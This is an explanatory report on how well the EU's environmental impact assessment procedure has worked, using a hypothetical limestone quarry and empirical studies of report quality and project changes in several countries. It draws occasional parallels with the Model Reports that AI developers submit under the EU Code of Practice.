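# How well EU environmental impact assessment has worked, and what that predicts for AI model reports

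## The two procedures, and two tests of whether a report works

In an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a public authority finds out what a large project, such as a motorway, a dam or a refinery, would probably do to its surroundings before deciding whether to allow it. The United States introduced the idea in its National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) reports that more than 100 countries practised EIA by 2004. A European directive has required it since 1985. A directive is a law that binds every member state to a result but lets each write its own detailed rules.

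In an EU environmental impact assessment (EIA), the developer proposing a project submits a report on its likely effects, called the EIA report. The competent authority, a public body that the member state designates, examines the report and decides whether to approve the project. Since August 2025 the EU has also asked the companies that build the most capable AI models for a written account of their models' risks. The two procedures are similar enough that four decades of experience with EIA offers some guide to the newer one.

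### A quarry, from proposal to monitoring

Suppose a company wants to dig limestone from an 18-hectare site between a village and a small river. The rules for such a quarry are in the EIA Directive, whose current text is EUR-Lex's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014).

The authority begins with screening, which settles whether the project needs an EIA. Some types of project always do, such as quarries of more than 25 hectares. For smaller quarries, the member state decides by setting its own thresholds, looking at each case, or both. In a case-by-case screening, the company describes the site and the emissions, waste and use of land and water it expects. The authority considers the size of the site, other projects nearby, wetlands or dense housing in the area, how likely the harm is and whether it is reversible. It has 90 days to decide, or longer in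 exceptional cases, and must publish its main reasons either way. The company may also offer mitigation, meaning measures to avoid or reduce harm. If it promises an earth bank to reduce noise and the authority finds that sufficient, the quarry can go ahead without an EIA report or the consultation that would have tested the promise.

If the authority requires an EIA, the company may ask it for an opinion on which effects the report should cover and in how much detail, a step known as scoping. The authority must consult the environmental agencies before it answers, and the report must follow the opinion. Scoping is optional unless national law makes it compulsory. In 2012 the European Commission proposed a revision of the Directive that would have required scoping in every case and set up a system of accredited experts to write the reports. Ministers objected to the extra cost and paperwork,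 according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, and the final text contains neither requirement.

Next the company produces the report and pays for it. It must use "competent experts", but it chooses them. The report has to describe the project, the present state of the site and how the site would probably develop without the quarry. It has to set out the likely significant effects, which here would include dust, blasting noise, lorries in the village and changes to the groundwater that feeds the river. It must also describe the mitigation the company intends, explain the forecasting methods and the main uncertainties, and end with a summary that a non-specialist can follow. The report has to cover only the reasonable alternatives "studied by the developer", so on the plain wording a company that never considered another site has little to report about one.

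The report then goes out for consultation. Environmental agencies and local authorities give their opinions, and the public has at least 30 days to comment while every option is still open. Environmental associations that meet the national requirements have a right to take part even if none of their members lives near the quarry. If the river runs into another member state, that state and its residents can comment too.

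After that the authority carries out its own examination. It must have enough expertise, or access to it, and can demand more information from the company. The Directive has no rule on fees, so national law determines whether the company also pays for this work. The authority then writes a "reasoned conclusion" on the significant effects. In a 2011 judgment against Ireland, the Court of Justice of the EU held that an authority must investigate and analyse the effects itself, not just collect the file and bear it in mind. The European Commission's *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (2022) reprints the judgment in a collection of rulings.

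The authority then decides whether to grant development consent. The company may not start work without this permission, as the Court held in a 2008 case against Ireland. A consent must include the reasoned conclusion, any environmental conditions and the promised mitigation, with monitoring where appropriate. If the authority refuses consent, it must give its main reasons. People with a sufficient interest can challenge the decision in court, through a procedure that must not be prohibitively expensive.

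The authority does not have to refuse consent to a harmful project. Article 8 requires it only to take the report and the consultation "duly into account". In the 2013 *Leth* case, which concerned aircraft noise and the value of a house, the Court held that the Directive prescribes an assessment but does not set rules for weighing environmental harm against other considerations or prohibit projects that do harm. So the authority could conclude that the quarry will dry out the river each summer, publish that conclusion, and still grant consent because the region needs limestone. Other law might stop the quarry, for instance if the site were a protected habitat, but the EIA Directive alone would not. It is therefore unfair to judge EIA by the number of bad projects it blocks, since the Directive does not require authorities to block them, but it is still fair to ask whether the information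 changes anything.

The last step is monitoring. Member states must ensure that the company carries out the mitigation, and must set procedures for monitoring significant harm, in proportion to the project's size and effects. The Directive does not specify who does the monitoring or who pays for it. Parliament's environment committee had wanted the revision to require authorities to order corrective measures where monitoring showed that mitigation was failing or found unforeseen harm. The adopted text left out that duty, so on this point EU law requires less after consent than before it.

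### How the Directive reached its present form

The original Directive dates from 1985, and member states had until July 1988 to write it into national law. According to the European Commission's summary of the later changes, a 1997 amendment widened the range of projects covered, made EIA compulsory for more of them, and introduced screening criteria and a minimum content for the report. A 2003 amendment aligned the rules on public participation with the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on access to information and justice in environmental matters. A small 2009 amendment added projects that capture and store carbon dioxide, and in 2011 the EU codified the Directive and its amendments in a single text. The 2014 amendment defined EIA as a process that ends in the authority's reasoned conclusion, and added rules on expertise, conflicts of interest, monitoring and penalties.

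In October 2013 Parliament voted, by 339 to 293, that an authority should in no way depend on the developer, and that the people who check a report should be independent of both. The compromise it approved in 2014, by 528 votes to 35 according to Parltrack, is weaker. An authority that is also the developer, as when a public body builds a road, must keep the two functions appropriately separate. Each member state may decide whether to require independent review of the report.

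In December 2025 the Commission proposed a further change, a regulation to speed up environmental assessments. According to the European Parliament's *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)*, it would set maximum time limits for EIA, and an extension to an existing project would need a full assessment only if it involved major works with risks at least similar to those of the original. National governments settled their negotiating position on 30 September 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Simplification* (2026), and Parliament adopted its own in November by 367 votes to 268. The Slovak news agency TASR, in *EP prijal pozíciu k nariadeniu o urýchlení environmentálnych hodnotení*, reports that Parliament wants screening done in 45 days and the whole procedure in 300, excluding the time the developer needs to write the report. Parliament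 also wants member states to publish an assessment of how many staff their authorities need, which is sensible, since a deadline does little good if an authority lacks the staff to read the reports. The Council and Parliament have yet to agree on a text.

### The Model Report

The EU's newer document, the Model Report, comes from the Code of Practice of July 2025. AI developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they meet their duties for general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A developer that signs the Code's safety and security provisions writes a report on each model they cover, describing the model's risks and safeguards. It sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. As with the quarry, the party that wants to go ahead does the assessment. The AI Office can read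 the report and ask questions about it, but there is no equivalent of development consent, so the developer can release the model without approval.

### Procedural and substantive effectiveness

One test of such a report is procedural effectiveness, or whether the parties carried out the assessment as the rules require. The other is substantive effectiveness, or whether the assessment changed a decision, a design or an outcome. Cashmore and colleagues, who take this old distinction from earlier EIA research, define substantive effectiveness more broadly, as whether EIA achieves its purposes, but people disagree about those purposes. A local resident may consider the assessment of a proposed quarry effective only if the company abandons or redesigns the project, while the company may care about the cost, the delay and whether it gets permission. Whether the assessment changed something is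 a narrower test, but people who want different things from the quarry can at least agree on whether a change happened.

A report can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the quarry company submits a complete report, the village has its 30 days, the authority writes a careful conclusion, and the company then digs exactly the pit it had planned before the assessment. Everyone followed the procedure, but it had no substantive effect. Conversely, a poor report may annoy the villagers so much that they organise and get the company to move its haul road. For a Model Report, the procedural test is whether the AI developer followed the Code, and the substantive test is whether it altered, delayed or withheld a model because of the assessment's findings.

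Most research has examined the procedural side, which is easier to study. A researcher can go through an EIA report with a checklist and mark what is missing, and a second researcher can repeat the exercise. The substantive side has no such document. Measuring an EIA's effect on a quarry would require knowing how the quarry would have turned out without one, which nobody can observe. The next best method would be to compare it with a similar project that escaped assessment, but the projects that escape are mostly the ones that seemed too small or harmless to need it.

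Researchers usually study EIA's influence by asking the people involved. Cashmore and colleagues tabulated twelve studies, published between 1993 and 2002, of whether EIA influenced consent or design. Eleven relied at least in part on questionnaires or interviews with planning officers, developers, consultants or the bodies consulted, and the table lists no comparison group for any of them. The twelfth analysed 18 reports from Britain, Germany and Spain. A different team handled each country, so one team's "major" changes may look larger than another's "minor" ones only because the teams used the words differently.

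A Dutch government study of 1994, from the same table, shows most clearly how much the method matters. The researchers judged the effect of ten assessments in three ways. Going by the project documents, they found two of the ten effective, directly or indirectly. When they also reconstructed what had happened in each case, the figure rose to four. Going by what the participants believed, it was six. Ten cases are far too few to give a rate for the Netherlands, but the same ten were judged each time, so the differences come from the method.

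Participants may overstate how well EIA works. In one large international survey, 170 of the 324 responses came from members of the International Association for Impact Assessment, the profession's own body. The profession habitually finds that EIA does some good and could do more, and Cashmore and colleagues quote the Swedish researcher Lars Emmelin's response: "what else would one expect an emerging profession to state?" A study of 40 British decisions by Christopher Wood and Carys Jones suggests that officials exaggerate too. Where planning officers told the researchers that EIA had more than a marginal influence, the summary reports they had written at the time did not reflect it. Answers also tend to be more favourable when the question is broader. Many officers credited EIA with substantial or considerable influence, yet almost none thought that the decision would have gone the other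 way without it.

Some effects go uncounted, however, which can make measured influence too low. A company that knows it will face an assessment may drop its worst site before it applies, leaving no file for researchers to find. Cashmore and colleagues cite some evidence of this deterrent effect but concede that it would be extremely difficult to quantify. Changes the company makes while its experts are still working are nearly as hard to trace, because often only the company knows the original design. Influence measured from documents is therefore probably too low and influence measured by survey too high. The best estimate lies between them, and the gap can be wide.

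Seven of the twelve studies are British, but they count as evidence about the EU's system because the UK was a member state and applied the Directive when the research was done. The UK's break with EU law came much later. The copy of *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) on the UK government's legislation site belongs to a collection that includes EU law only up to 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020. The seven studies provide only five separate bodies of data, since one reuses the data of another and a third covers part of a larger sample. Six of them appeared by 1997, before member states had to apply that year's amendment, and all seven precede the 2014 rules on expertise, conflicts of interest and monitoring. They show how EIA worked in its first fifteen years or so, under a weaker text than the one in force now.

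## Report quality: eight EU countries in the 1990s, and studies since

The best-known checklist for marking an EIA report is the Lee and Colley package, which Norman Lee and Raymond Colley developed at the University of Manchester when the first British reports appeared. Colley wrote an early version in 1989, and *Reviewing the Quality of Environmental Statements and Environmental Appraisals* (Lee, Colley and colleagues, 1999) updated it for the 1997 amendment. "Environmental statement" is the older British name for an EIA report. The package is meant for planners, developers, consultants and campaigners as well as researchers, so reviewers need to know the rules and the basics of impact assessment but don't need to be experts on water, noise or wildlife. Lee, Colley and colleagues estimate that a 50-page report takes about three hours to review.

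### How reviewers grade a report

The package contains 52 detailed criteria, such as whether the report shows the site on a map or identifies the sources of its data. Lee and colleagues group the criteria into 17 categories and the categories into four areas. Area 1 covers the description of the project, the site and the baseline (the state of the environment if the project did not go ahead). Area 2 covers the identification and evaluation of the main impacts, Area 3 covers alternatives and mitigation, and Area 4 covers how clearly and fairly the report presents its results. The reviewer grades the criteria, uses those grades to grade each category, does the same for each area, and finally grades the whole report.

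The grades run from A to F. An A means the authors did the work well and left nothing important incomplete, and a B allows minor omissions. A C is "just satisfactory" despite omissions, while a D is "just unsatisfactory", with some parts well attempted. An E means significant omissions, and an F means the authors did important tasks poorly or skipped them. Grades A to C count as satisfactory, so a pass rate treats a C the same as an A. Two reviewers who differ by one grade can also disagree about whether a report passes, if one gives it a C and the other a D.

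Lee and colleagues chose letter grades instead of numbers to discourage reviewers from adding up the marks. Reviewers should decide how much each criterion matters for the project and consider anything relevant that the criteria miss, rather than average the grades in a category.

For the groundwater chapter of the report on the invented quarry, the company sank three boreholes, measured the water level from April to September, fed the readings into a standard computer model and concluded that the river's flow "may fall slightly in dry months". One category in Area 2 has three criteria for predicting how large an impact will be.

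| Criterion | What the chapter contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data, with any gaps admitted and dealt with | Six months of readings, and an explanation of how the company estimated the winter levels it did not measure | C |
| Suitable methods, properly described | A standard model, with its assumptions set out in full | A |
| Predictions in measurable quantities, with ranges where possible | "May fall slightly", and no figure | E |

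A careful reviewer would probably give the category a D, even though these grades would average a C, which is a pass, if A counted as 1 and F as 6. The authority needs to know how much water the river would lose, and the company has not told it. A second reviewer, working separately, might be more impressed by the model and give the category a C. The two would then reread the chapter together and try to agree on a grade. That grade would count towards Area 2, along with the grades for identifying impacts, choosing which to study closely and judging how much they matter. The report could still earn a C overall if it was strong elsewhere, since the final grade is also a matter of judgement.

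Lee and colleagues add a separate check on whether a report meets the legal minimum, which requires 20 specified criteria (22 under the 1997 amendment) to be satisfactory or not applicable. The 20 include the data behind a prediction, but not the criterion on measurable predictions. The groundwater chapter's C for data would therefore be enough, although readers couldn't tell from the chapter how much water the river would lose. The 20 also include the developer's commitment to mitigation, but not evidence that the mitigation would work.

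A report with honest, well-documented forecasts can earn an A even if those forecasts turn out to be wrong. Lee and colleagues tell reviewers to look for omissions, unsuitable methods, biased data and conclusions given without reasons, but not to refute the report's findings or substitute their own.

It is less clear how much the grades depend on the reviewer. Lee and colleagues tested each draft of their checklist on two or more reviewers, reworded ambiguous criteria, and reported substantial agreement, particularly on the higher-level grades. Põder and Lukki (2011) tested a similar checklist from the European Commission by giving a report on an Estonian oil refinery to 41 students who had just finished a course in EIA. The grades varied so much that they considered the checklist method itself at fault. Students are not practised reviewers, and the Manchester procedure uses a second reviewer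 partly to catch such disagreements. Still, one person's grade for one report is much less reliable than a pass rate for a large sample, where harsh and lenient readings partly cancel out. Pass rates are most useful for comparing reports marked by the same people.

### The rise in the 1990s

The first British reports were mostly poor. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Lee and Brown in which two-thirds of a sample from 1988 and 1989 were unsatisfactory, and Wood and Jones got very similar results from a different sample. Among reports completed in 1990 and 1991, about two-fifths were unsatisfactory. Ireland's early reports were even worse than Britain's, but by 1991–92 around 60% of reports were satisfactory in both countries.

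Barker and Wood (1999), in *An evaluation of EIA system performance in eight EU countries*, extended the comparison to Germany, Spain, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Portugal as well as the UK and Ireland. The share of satisfactory reports rose from 50% in a sample from 1990–91 to 71% in one from 1994–96. Lee and colleagues give the same figures for the same countries from a study the European Commission published in 1996, and list it among the studies that used their package.

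Barker and Wood credit the improvement to better guidance, training and experience. That is plausible, since the people who wrote the 1988 reports had never written one under the Directive, and by 1994 many consultants would have written several. They also note that all eight countries had made major or minor changes to their EIA procedures, and that these changes had improved practice or probably would. The 1997 amendment came too late to explain any of the improvement.

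The later sample may also have contained easier projects. A report on a short bypass is simpler to write than one on a chemical works, so a shift from one to the other would raise the pass rate even if report writers had not improved. Glasson and colleagues (1997) addressed this for Britain by pairing reports from two periods that matched in project type, location and other characteristics. They still found an improvement, although they considered many of the later reports unsatisfactory. Wende (2002), who graded 145 German reports from 1990 to 1997 by his own criteria, also found that quality had risen. Three different methods gave the same result, so the improvement was probably real.

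Experience does not always improve reports, however. Tzoumis and Finegold (2000) examined the US Environmental Protection Agency's ratings of 9,405 environmental impact statements between 1970 and 1997. They expected the information in the statements to improve as agencies learned, but found that it had not. The rise in quality in Europe may therefore be partly due to a very low starting point, or to guidance and procedural changes, as well as to practice.

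Lee and colleagues caution that results varied between countries partly because of sample sizes, which they do not give. As a rough guide, if reviewers draw reports at random, a rise from 50% to 71% will seldom occur by chance once there are about 40 reports in each period. Split across eight countries, 40 reports is only five each, so one report would move a country's pass rate by 20 points. The overall rise could therefore be reliable even if the figure for any single country meant very little. The eight did not include France, Italy, the Netherlands or any country that joined the EU from 1995 onwards, so the 71% does not describe the EU as a whole.

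Nearly three reports in ten failed even in the better period. Barker and Wood also saw no clear trend in how often or how much assessment changed projects, so better reports did not visibly lead to more changes.

### Authorities as judges of quality

The competent authority is supposed to notice when a report is bad. But its officers can fill gaps in a report by asking the developer for more information or consulting an environmental agency, and they may accept a weak report because the application as a whole had enough information. The package's test is stricter, and a topic passes only if the report itself has enough information for an informed decision without further advice. An officer who wants to grant permission on the strength of a report also has a reason not to call it inadequate.

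Even so, officials are not always lenient graders. Jalava and colleagues (2010) had public officials and consultants grade EIA reports with the Commission's checklist, and the officials gave slightly but consistently lower grades. In an experiment by Peterson (2010), 24 professionals from authorities and consultancies reviewed the same report, first alone and then in groups. The groups gave its main sections lower grades than their members had given alone. Officials who discuss a report with colleagues may well find faults they would miss alone.

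This matters because EU law leaves quality control largely to national authorities, as the European Commission's *On the application and effectiveness of the EIA Directive* (2009) notes. The report also describes major differences in quality between member states and within them. In response to questionnaires sent in 2007 and 2008, many governments told the Commission that poor information in EIA documents was a problem. The report gives no pass rate to show how common the problem was. But governments have little reason to exaggerate the faults of documents that their own authorities accept, so their complaint is more convincing than praise from them would have been.

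The European Commission listed several possible remedies, including accrediting EIA consultants, having independent consultants write the reports, getting outside experts to review them, keeping the data up to date, and making scoping compulsory. The amendment that followed, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/52/EU* (2014), names better quality as one of its purposes but requires neither accreditation nor scoping. The authority is still responsible for noticing when the developer's chosen experts fall short.

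### Where reports are weakest

Lee and colleagues found, in British and other studies, that reports tended to score better in Areas 1 and 4 than in Areas 2 and 3. Authors described the project and its surroundings fairly well, which is familiar work, but were weaker at quantifying waste or baseline conditions. They also learned to present their results clearly, though subtler faults such as hidden bias persisted.

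In Area 2 the worst categories were scoping, predicting the size of impacts and deciding which impacts were significant. In Area 3, authors often gave alternatives too little attention, in many cases because the assessment started after the developer had settled the main choices. They also overlooked mitigation measures, or described them without a firm commitment from the developer. An authority could therefore learn a good deal about the project from a typical report, but much less about how much harm it would do, what the alternatives were, and whether the promised mitigation would happen. A Model Report might well be uneven in the same way, since an AI developer can describe its model and its tests more easily than it can justify the judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

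Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2020) examined the same weak areas in *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, which assessed whether EIA reports meet the standards of the sciences they draw on. They read 68 reports from British Columbia, California, Brazil, Queensland, New Zealand, England and Wales, and the Mexican state of Veracruz, taking the ten most recent from most places. Only the reports from England and Wales fell under the Directive, and nearly all the assessments in the sample began between 2012 and 2015, before the 2014 amendment took effect. Ten reports are too few to rank England and Wales against the rest, but weaknesses that recur under seven different legal systems are unlikely to be caused by the features of any one system.

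One weakness was that many forecasts covered too short a period. Nine of the reports were for mines at risk of acid drainage, which happens when exposed rock makes water acidic. Researchers have recorded the damage decades and even centuries after a mine closed. Most of the mining reports had forecasts that ended zero to four years after closure, and only one, for a mine in British Columbia, had a forecast about as long as the research would justify. All nine proposed measures to prevent or treat the drainage, and these might have been enough at those sites. But the treatments tend to fail without upkeep, and a forecast that ends after four years leaves out the period when somebody would have to keep paying for it.

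Singh and colleagues also tried to check whether each report covered a large enough area around the project to judge its effect on wildlife. Often they could not tell, because the report named a species without making clear which population was at risk. The reports were weaker still on the combined effects of several projects. Only 4% considered that such effects might reinforce or offset one another, and 28% gave results for combined effects without explaining the method.

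The other weakness was in how authors decided that an impact was "significant". This label matters because the authority uses it to decide what to weigh against the project's benefits. The median report listed two significant impacts from the project itself and none from its combination with other projects. In 69% of the reports, Singh and colleagues could not find a clear account of the criteria. Nearly half used numerical thresholds for some impacts, often without explaining why those thresholds were chosen. In all 68 reports, the authors relied on their professional judgement for most or all of the decisions, and in the EU the developer chooses and pays the authors.

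Professional judgement is unavoidable here, because no formula can settle how much noise a village should put up with, and experienced people may judge better than they can explain. But readers can't check a judgement without knowing the reasoning behind it. If the quarry's consultants call the loss of river water minor after comparing it with a legal limit, a villager can look up the limit, but has nothing to check if the consultants relied only on their own impression. Singh and colleagues found that stakeholders took part directly in the decision only in New Zealand, where Maori participants in five assessments identified the cultural values at risk and assessed the impacts on them.

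About a fifth of the reports rated impacts both before and after mitigation. These reports listed 447 significant impacts for which the developer proposed a remedy, and their writers considered only 22 of them still significant after the remedy. Singh and colleagues found no report that assessed both how well the measures would work and how uncertain that was. In the typical jurisdiction, 5% to 11% of the measures were so vague, with phrases such as "where feasible", that a reader could not tell what the developer would do.

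The low count of significant impacts could mean that the system works, as Singh and colleagues accept. A developer who finds a serious problem has every reason to keep adding remedies until it is no longer serious, and the worst projects may never reach the report stage. Singh and colleagues cannot rule this out, because they read the documents and did not visit the sites. But if the system worked well, the reports could still give reasons to expect each measure to succeed, and they almost never did. The 95% success rate is therefore best read as a measure of how much the report writers trusted their clients' promises.

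### Reports under the 2014 rules

Member states had to apply the 2014 amendment from May 2017, and there is little evidence on the quality of reports since then. The UK government's *Quality Review of Offshore Petroleum Development Environmental Statements Against the EIA directive* systematically reviews reports that offshore oil and gas developers submitted after the change. It covers one specialised industry in a country that has since left the EU, so its results would not apply to roads, housing or quarries elsewhere. *Implementation of the revised EIA Directive* (2024), a data collection on the amended Directive, draws conclusions about the costs, duration and benefits of EIA and screening. Researchers have apparently not repeated Barker and Wood's exercise for the newer rules by grading samples of reports from several member states before and after the change.

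Older legal reforms don't clearly show whether changing the law improves report quality. Portugal changed its EIA law in 2000, and Pinho and colleagues (2007) gave higher scores to reports from 2000–2003 than to those from the decade before. They thought the new law might be the reason, but general improvement over time could also explain the difference. In South Africa, Sandham and colleagues (2013) found that overall report quality had not improved after a reform.

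The rule on competent experts could have improved the weaker parts of reports, since expertise matters most in predicting impacts and judging their significance. The amendment also widened what a report has to contain, which may have made reports longer without making them better argued. The 71% from the mid-1990s will remain the closest figure to an EU-wide pass rate until someone grades a new set of reports from several countries.

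## Denmark, the Netherlands and Britain: how often assessment changed or stopped a project

Better reports help the environment and local people only if somebody acts on them. Researchers in Denmark, the Netherlands and Britain have counted how often developers changed projects that went through assessment. In each country, at least half of the projects changed, and most changes were small where researchers recorded their size. An international survey found that authorities rarely refused assessed projects. Only one of the British planning officers asked thought the authority would have made the opposite decision without an EIA.

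### Denmark: 36 projects, before and after the application

The most detailed evidence comes from Denmark. Christensen, Kørnøv and Nielsen (*EIA as Regulation*, 2005) report that about half of the projects they studied changed before the developer applied for permission, and more than 90% changed during the procedure. They considered most of the changes minor.

The research began as an evaluation for the Danish environment ministry, which Christensen, Elsborg and colleagues (2003) describe in *Udbyttet af VVM* (roughly, "What EIA yields"). They chose 36 projects: 13 livestock farms, 11 infrastructure projects such as roads and harbours, and 12 industrial or similar sites. Danish counties were usually the competent authorities and carried out most of the assessments themselves. The researchers read the counties' files and interviewed officials, applicants and the applicants' consultants.

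Changes made before the application are easy to miss. Suppose the consultants for the invented quarry warn the company that its pit would draw water from the river, and the company moves the edge of the pit back 100 metres before it applies. A researcher who sees only the application would conclude that assessment changed nothing, even though the prospect of assessment had already led the company to protect the river. The change was also cheapest at that stage, because the company only had to redraw a map. A year later it might have bought the extra land and signed contracts for the stone.

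Christensen and colleagues found that the files left out many of the changes made before the application. The files showed such changes in 5 of the 36 projects, but applicants and consultants reported them by telephone in 17 of the 33 projects for which there were answers. Few county officials had noticed these changes, because most of them started on a case only when the application arrived.

The interview figure is uncertain, though, because consultants and applicants gave different answers. Of 22 consultants, 14 (64%) said the project had changed, but only 8 of 29 applicants (28%) did. The total of 17 apparently counts a project if either of them said so. Consultants may remember changes that their clients never noticed, or they may be giving themselves credit for good advice.

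Some of these changes did nothing for the environment. Two livestock farmers applied for more animals than they had first planned, to avoid repeating the procedure soon. One consultant said his side had adapted the form of the application to the EIA rules without changing the project. Other changes were real. One farmer moved a slurry tank, and the planners of a container harbour at Stigsnæs moved its boundary back from protected areas.

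Once the application was in, discussion centred on the public hearings. The researchers logged 725 comments and proposals across the 36 projects, 619 of them from the two hearings that each project normally had. Infrastructure attracted 47 per project, against 10 for industry and 7 for farms. They did not try to trace every change to a comment, because one change often answered several complaints. Instead they judged how far each project had moved overall:

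| Type of project | Radical change | Considerable change | Minor change | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livestock farms (13) | 0 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| Infrastructure (11) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Industry and similar (12) | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| All (36) | 2 | 4 | 27 | 3 |

The 33 projects that changed include any that changed only before the application, so the share that changed during the procedure could be slightly below the later paper's 90%. More importantly, only six of the 36 projects (17%) changed more than slightly. All six were infrastructure projects, and none of the 25 farms and industrial sites changed that much.

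County officials explained that an industrial company usually arrived with a nearly finished design and already knew what its ordinary environmental permit would require. A road has to connect two towns, but its route stays undecided for longer. An AI developer that writes a Model Report on a model it has already trained is probably more like the industrial company than the road planner.

Billund Airport is an example of a large change to a project. In November 1995 it applied to build a second, parallel runway. The two counties involved put seven options out for public comment, and people objected that the new flight paths would bring noise to built-up areas. County politicians at first kept the second runway as the main option. After officials studied the noise more closely, the politicians chose to adapt the existing runway instead. Aircraft would turn 30 degrees away from the town, and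 the noisiest could not fly at night. The change saved 350 million kroner and spared some valuable natural areas, though the counties reserved land for a possible second runway later.

A saving that large is a reason to drop a runway regardless of noise, so the assessment may not deserve all the credit. But the airport had applied for the runway, and the cheaper option came from a procedure that required the counties to compare alternatives. The other radical case was a gas storage facility near Tønder. The developer changed the type of drilling, and the project then stalled because the decision-makers preferred a double pipeline under the sea.

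It is harder to know how many of the smaller changes would have happened anyway. *Mission Impossible*, by Kørnøv, Christensen and Nielsen, examined the mitigation that counties demanded in the same cases. Most of it was equipment added to a finished design, and few measures prevented the harm at its source. Counties sometimes demanded mitigation for an impact that their own report had not called significant, and Kørnøv and colleagues suggest that measures such as noise screens had become routine. Counties would have demanded routine measures without an EIA. The Danish figure of 90% is therefore a good estimate of how often projects changed during an assessment, but it overstates how often they changed because of it. One official guessed that projects came out perhaps 10% or 20% better.

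### The Netherlands: 100 projects by telephone

In the largest national study, Ten Heuvelhof and Nauta (1997) collected more than 600 telephone responses from people involved in 100 Dutch projects. Cashmore and colleagues include the results in their review of what EIA had achieved. Respondents reported a clear direct impact in 79% of projects. This figure is close to the Danish result, but it counts influence on people's opinions (68% of projects) as well as on design (52%).

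If a project counted towards the 79% on either ground, then in 27% of projects the assessment influenced opinions but left the design alone. A councillor who has understood the groundwater chapter may vote differently, or ask for a stricter condition next time, but a quarry could still go ahead as the company drew it. The 52% of projects whose design did change is the better figure to compare with other countries. It agrees with the smaller Dutch government study of ten assessments, half of which influenced the development of the project.

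Ten Heuvelhof and Nauta also asked whether the assessment had been worth the cost and time. Respondents rated the net benefit as large in 14% of projects, reasonable in 26%, small in 30% and nonexistent in 30%. So they saw little or no net benefit in six out of ten projects, even though assessment had supposedly had a clear impact on four out of five.

The sample for this question fell from 100 to 98 because two developers could not answer it, so the answers probably came from developers. Developers bear the delay and, in most countries, pay for the report, while much of the benefit goes to neighbours and wildlife. They therefore have reason to value an assessment at less than it is worth to everyone else. It is mildly encouraging, then, that they saw at least some net benefit in 70% of cases.

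### Britain: 40 planning decisions

Wood and Jones (1997), in *The Effect of Environmental Assessment on UK Local Planning Authority Decisions*, studied whether assessment affected planning decisions. They reviewed the documents for 40 consent decisions and interviewed planners, developers and consultants.

Developers modified 68% of the projects in the British study: 31% only before they published the EIA report, 16% only afterwards and 21% at both stages. Just over half had therefore changed by the time the public saw the report, much the same as the share of Danish projects that changed before the application. The two shares are not quite comparable, because British developers normally carried out the assessment before they applied, while in Denmark the county's assessment came after the application. The British share therefore includes changes that consultants suggested while writing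 the report.

Other British studies from the decade found slightly lower shares. Kobus and Lee (1993) found minor changes in 47% of cases and major ones in 11%, and in a larger sample that included theirs, the total was 51%. The British share seems to be between one half and two-thirds. But changes don't always benefit the environment. Frost (1997) found that in half of all cases developers altered the design after publishing the report, and Cashmore and colleagues point out that this can make the promised mitigation obsolete. For example, if the quarry company moves its haul road after publishing the report, the earth bank may no longer be beside it.

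Wood and Jones then asked planning officers about the decision. Officers said that the EIA had a substantial or considerable influence on the recommendation to the council in 35% of cases, a moderate or less definite influence in 26%, a marginal influence in 29% and none in 5%. They also said that environmental issues had been the overriding consideration in 37% of cases.

But only one officer (3%) thought the decision would have been reversed without the EIA. Another 47% said the EIA had made no difference at all to the decision. The other 50% thought the decision would have been the same but saw other benefits, mainly extra information to consider and material for writing conditions.

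In that one case, the EIA may have stopped a bad project, or a thorough report may have reassured the council enough to permit a project it would otherwise have refused. The 3% is also imprecise, because one case in a sample of about 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 13%.

The officers may also have understated how often the EIA changed decisions. Saying that a decision would have been different without the EIA means admitting that they might have got it wrong, and professional pride would push some of them to say that they would have seen the problem anyway. But even if the true rate were several times higher, the EIA would have left most decisions unchanged.

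The officers said they used the reports to set the terms of permission, such as which hours a site could work, which trees had to stay and how much noise was too much. They also used the reports as a starting point for questions. They asked developers for more information in 68% of cases, although nearly three-quarters of the officers considered the report adequate for the decision.

### Refusals

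The three national studies provide little information about how often authorities refuse projects. Christensen and colleagues timed all 36 Danish projects up to the day the county council adopted the plan that allowed them, so their sample apparently contained no refusals. The figures Cashmore and colleagues took from the British and Dutch research do not include a refusal rate.

A 1996 international survey by the Netherlands Commission for EIA, an independent expert body, covered how often assessed projects were rejected. Of the fourteen jurisdictions that replied, six reported rejecting none and eight put the share between 1% and 20%. That range is so wide that an authority that refused one project in a hundred would have given the same answer as one that refused one in five. The survey was not limited to the EU, and the answers may have been officials' estimates.

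In the same survey, six of the fourteen jurisdictions said that they approved more than 80% of projects with minor modifications or none. Denmark would have belonged with those six. Although more than 90% of the Danish projects changed, 30 of the 36 (83%) changed slightly or not at all.

A refusal rate is also a poor measure of what EIA adds. Authorities turned down noisy factories and ugly quarries long before 1985, and they may refuse an assessed project because of traffic, local opposition or a change of political control. Developers resubmit some refused projects a year later in a smaller version.

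More recent refusal rates that are comparable across the EU are hard to find. One reason is that many member states did not keep accurate annual figures for EIA, according to the European Commission's *Application and Effectiveness of the EIA Directive* (2003). Without a count of its assessments, a country cannot work out what share ended in refusal. Until governments keep that count, claims that EIA hardly ever stops a project rest on a survey from the 1990s and the general experience of people in the field.

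### Projects that nobody proposes

Defenders of EIA reasonably argue that refusal rates are low because companies drop their worst sites before they apply. On this view, a good system would produce few refusals. Cashmore and colleagues cite evidence of this deterrence from the Netherlands Commission for EIA and the British researcher John Glasson.

The Danish evaluation shows how assessment could improve projects without any being refused. Several counties had noticed that livestock applications improved as farmers' consultants got used to the procedure, because the consultants dealt with a number of problems before applying. The same few consultants handled many similar farms, so once a county had made its usual demands known, they could build them into the next application.

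The counties also saw that farmers whose plans were close to the size that required an EIA often changed them to stay below it. These farms could not appear among the 36 projects, which had all gone through a full EIA. If a farmer cuts a planned extension from 300 animals to 240 to avoid an EIA, the area gets less slurry, which is some gain. But the farmer chose 240 to stay under the limit, and it may still be too many for a nearby stream.

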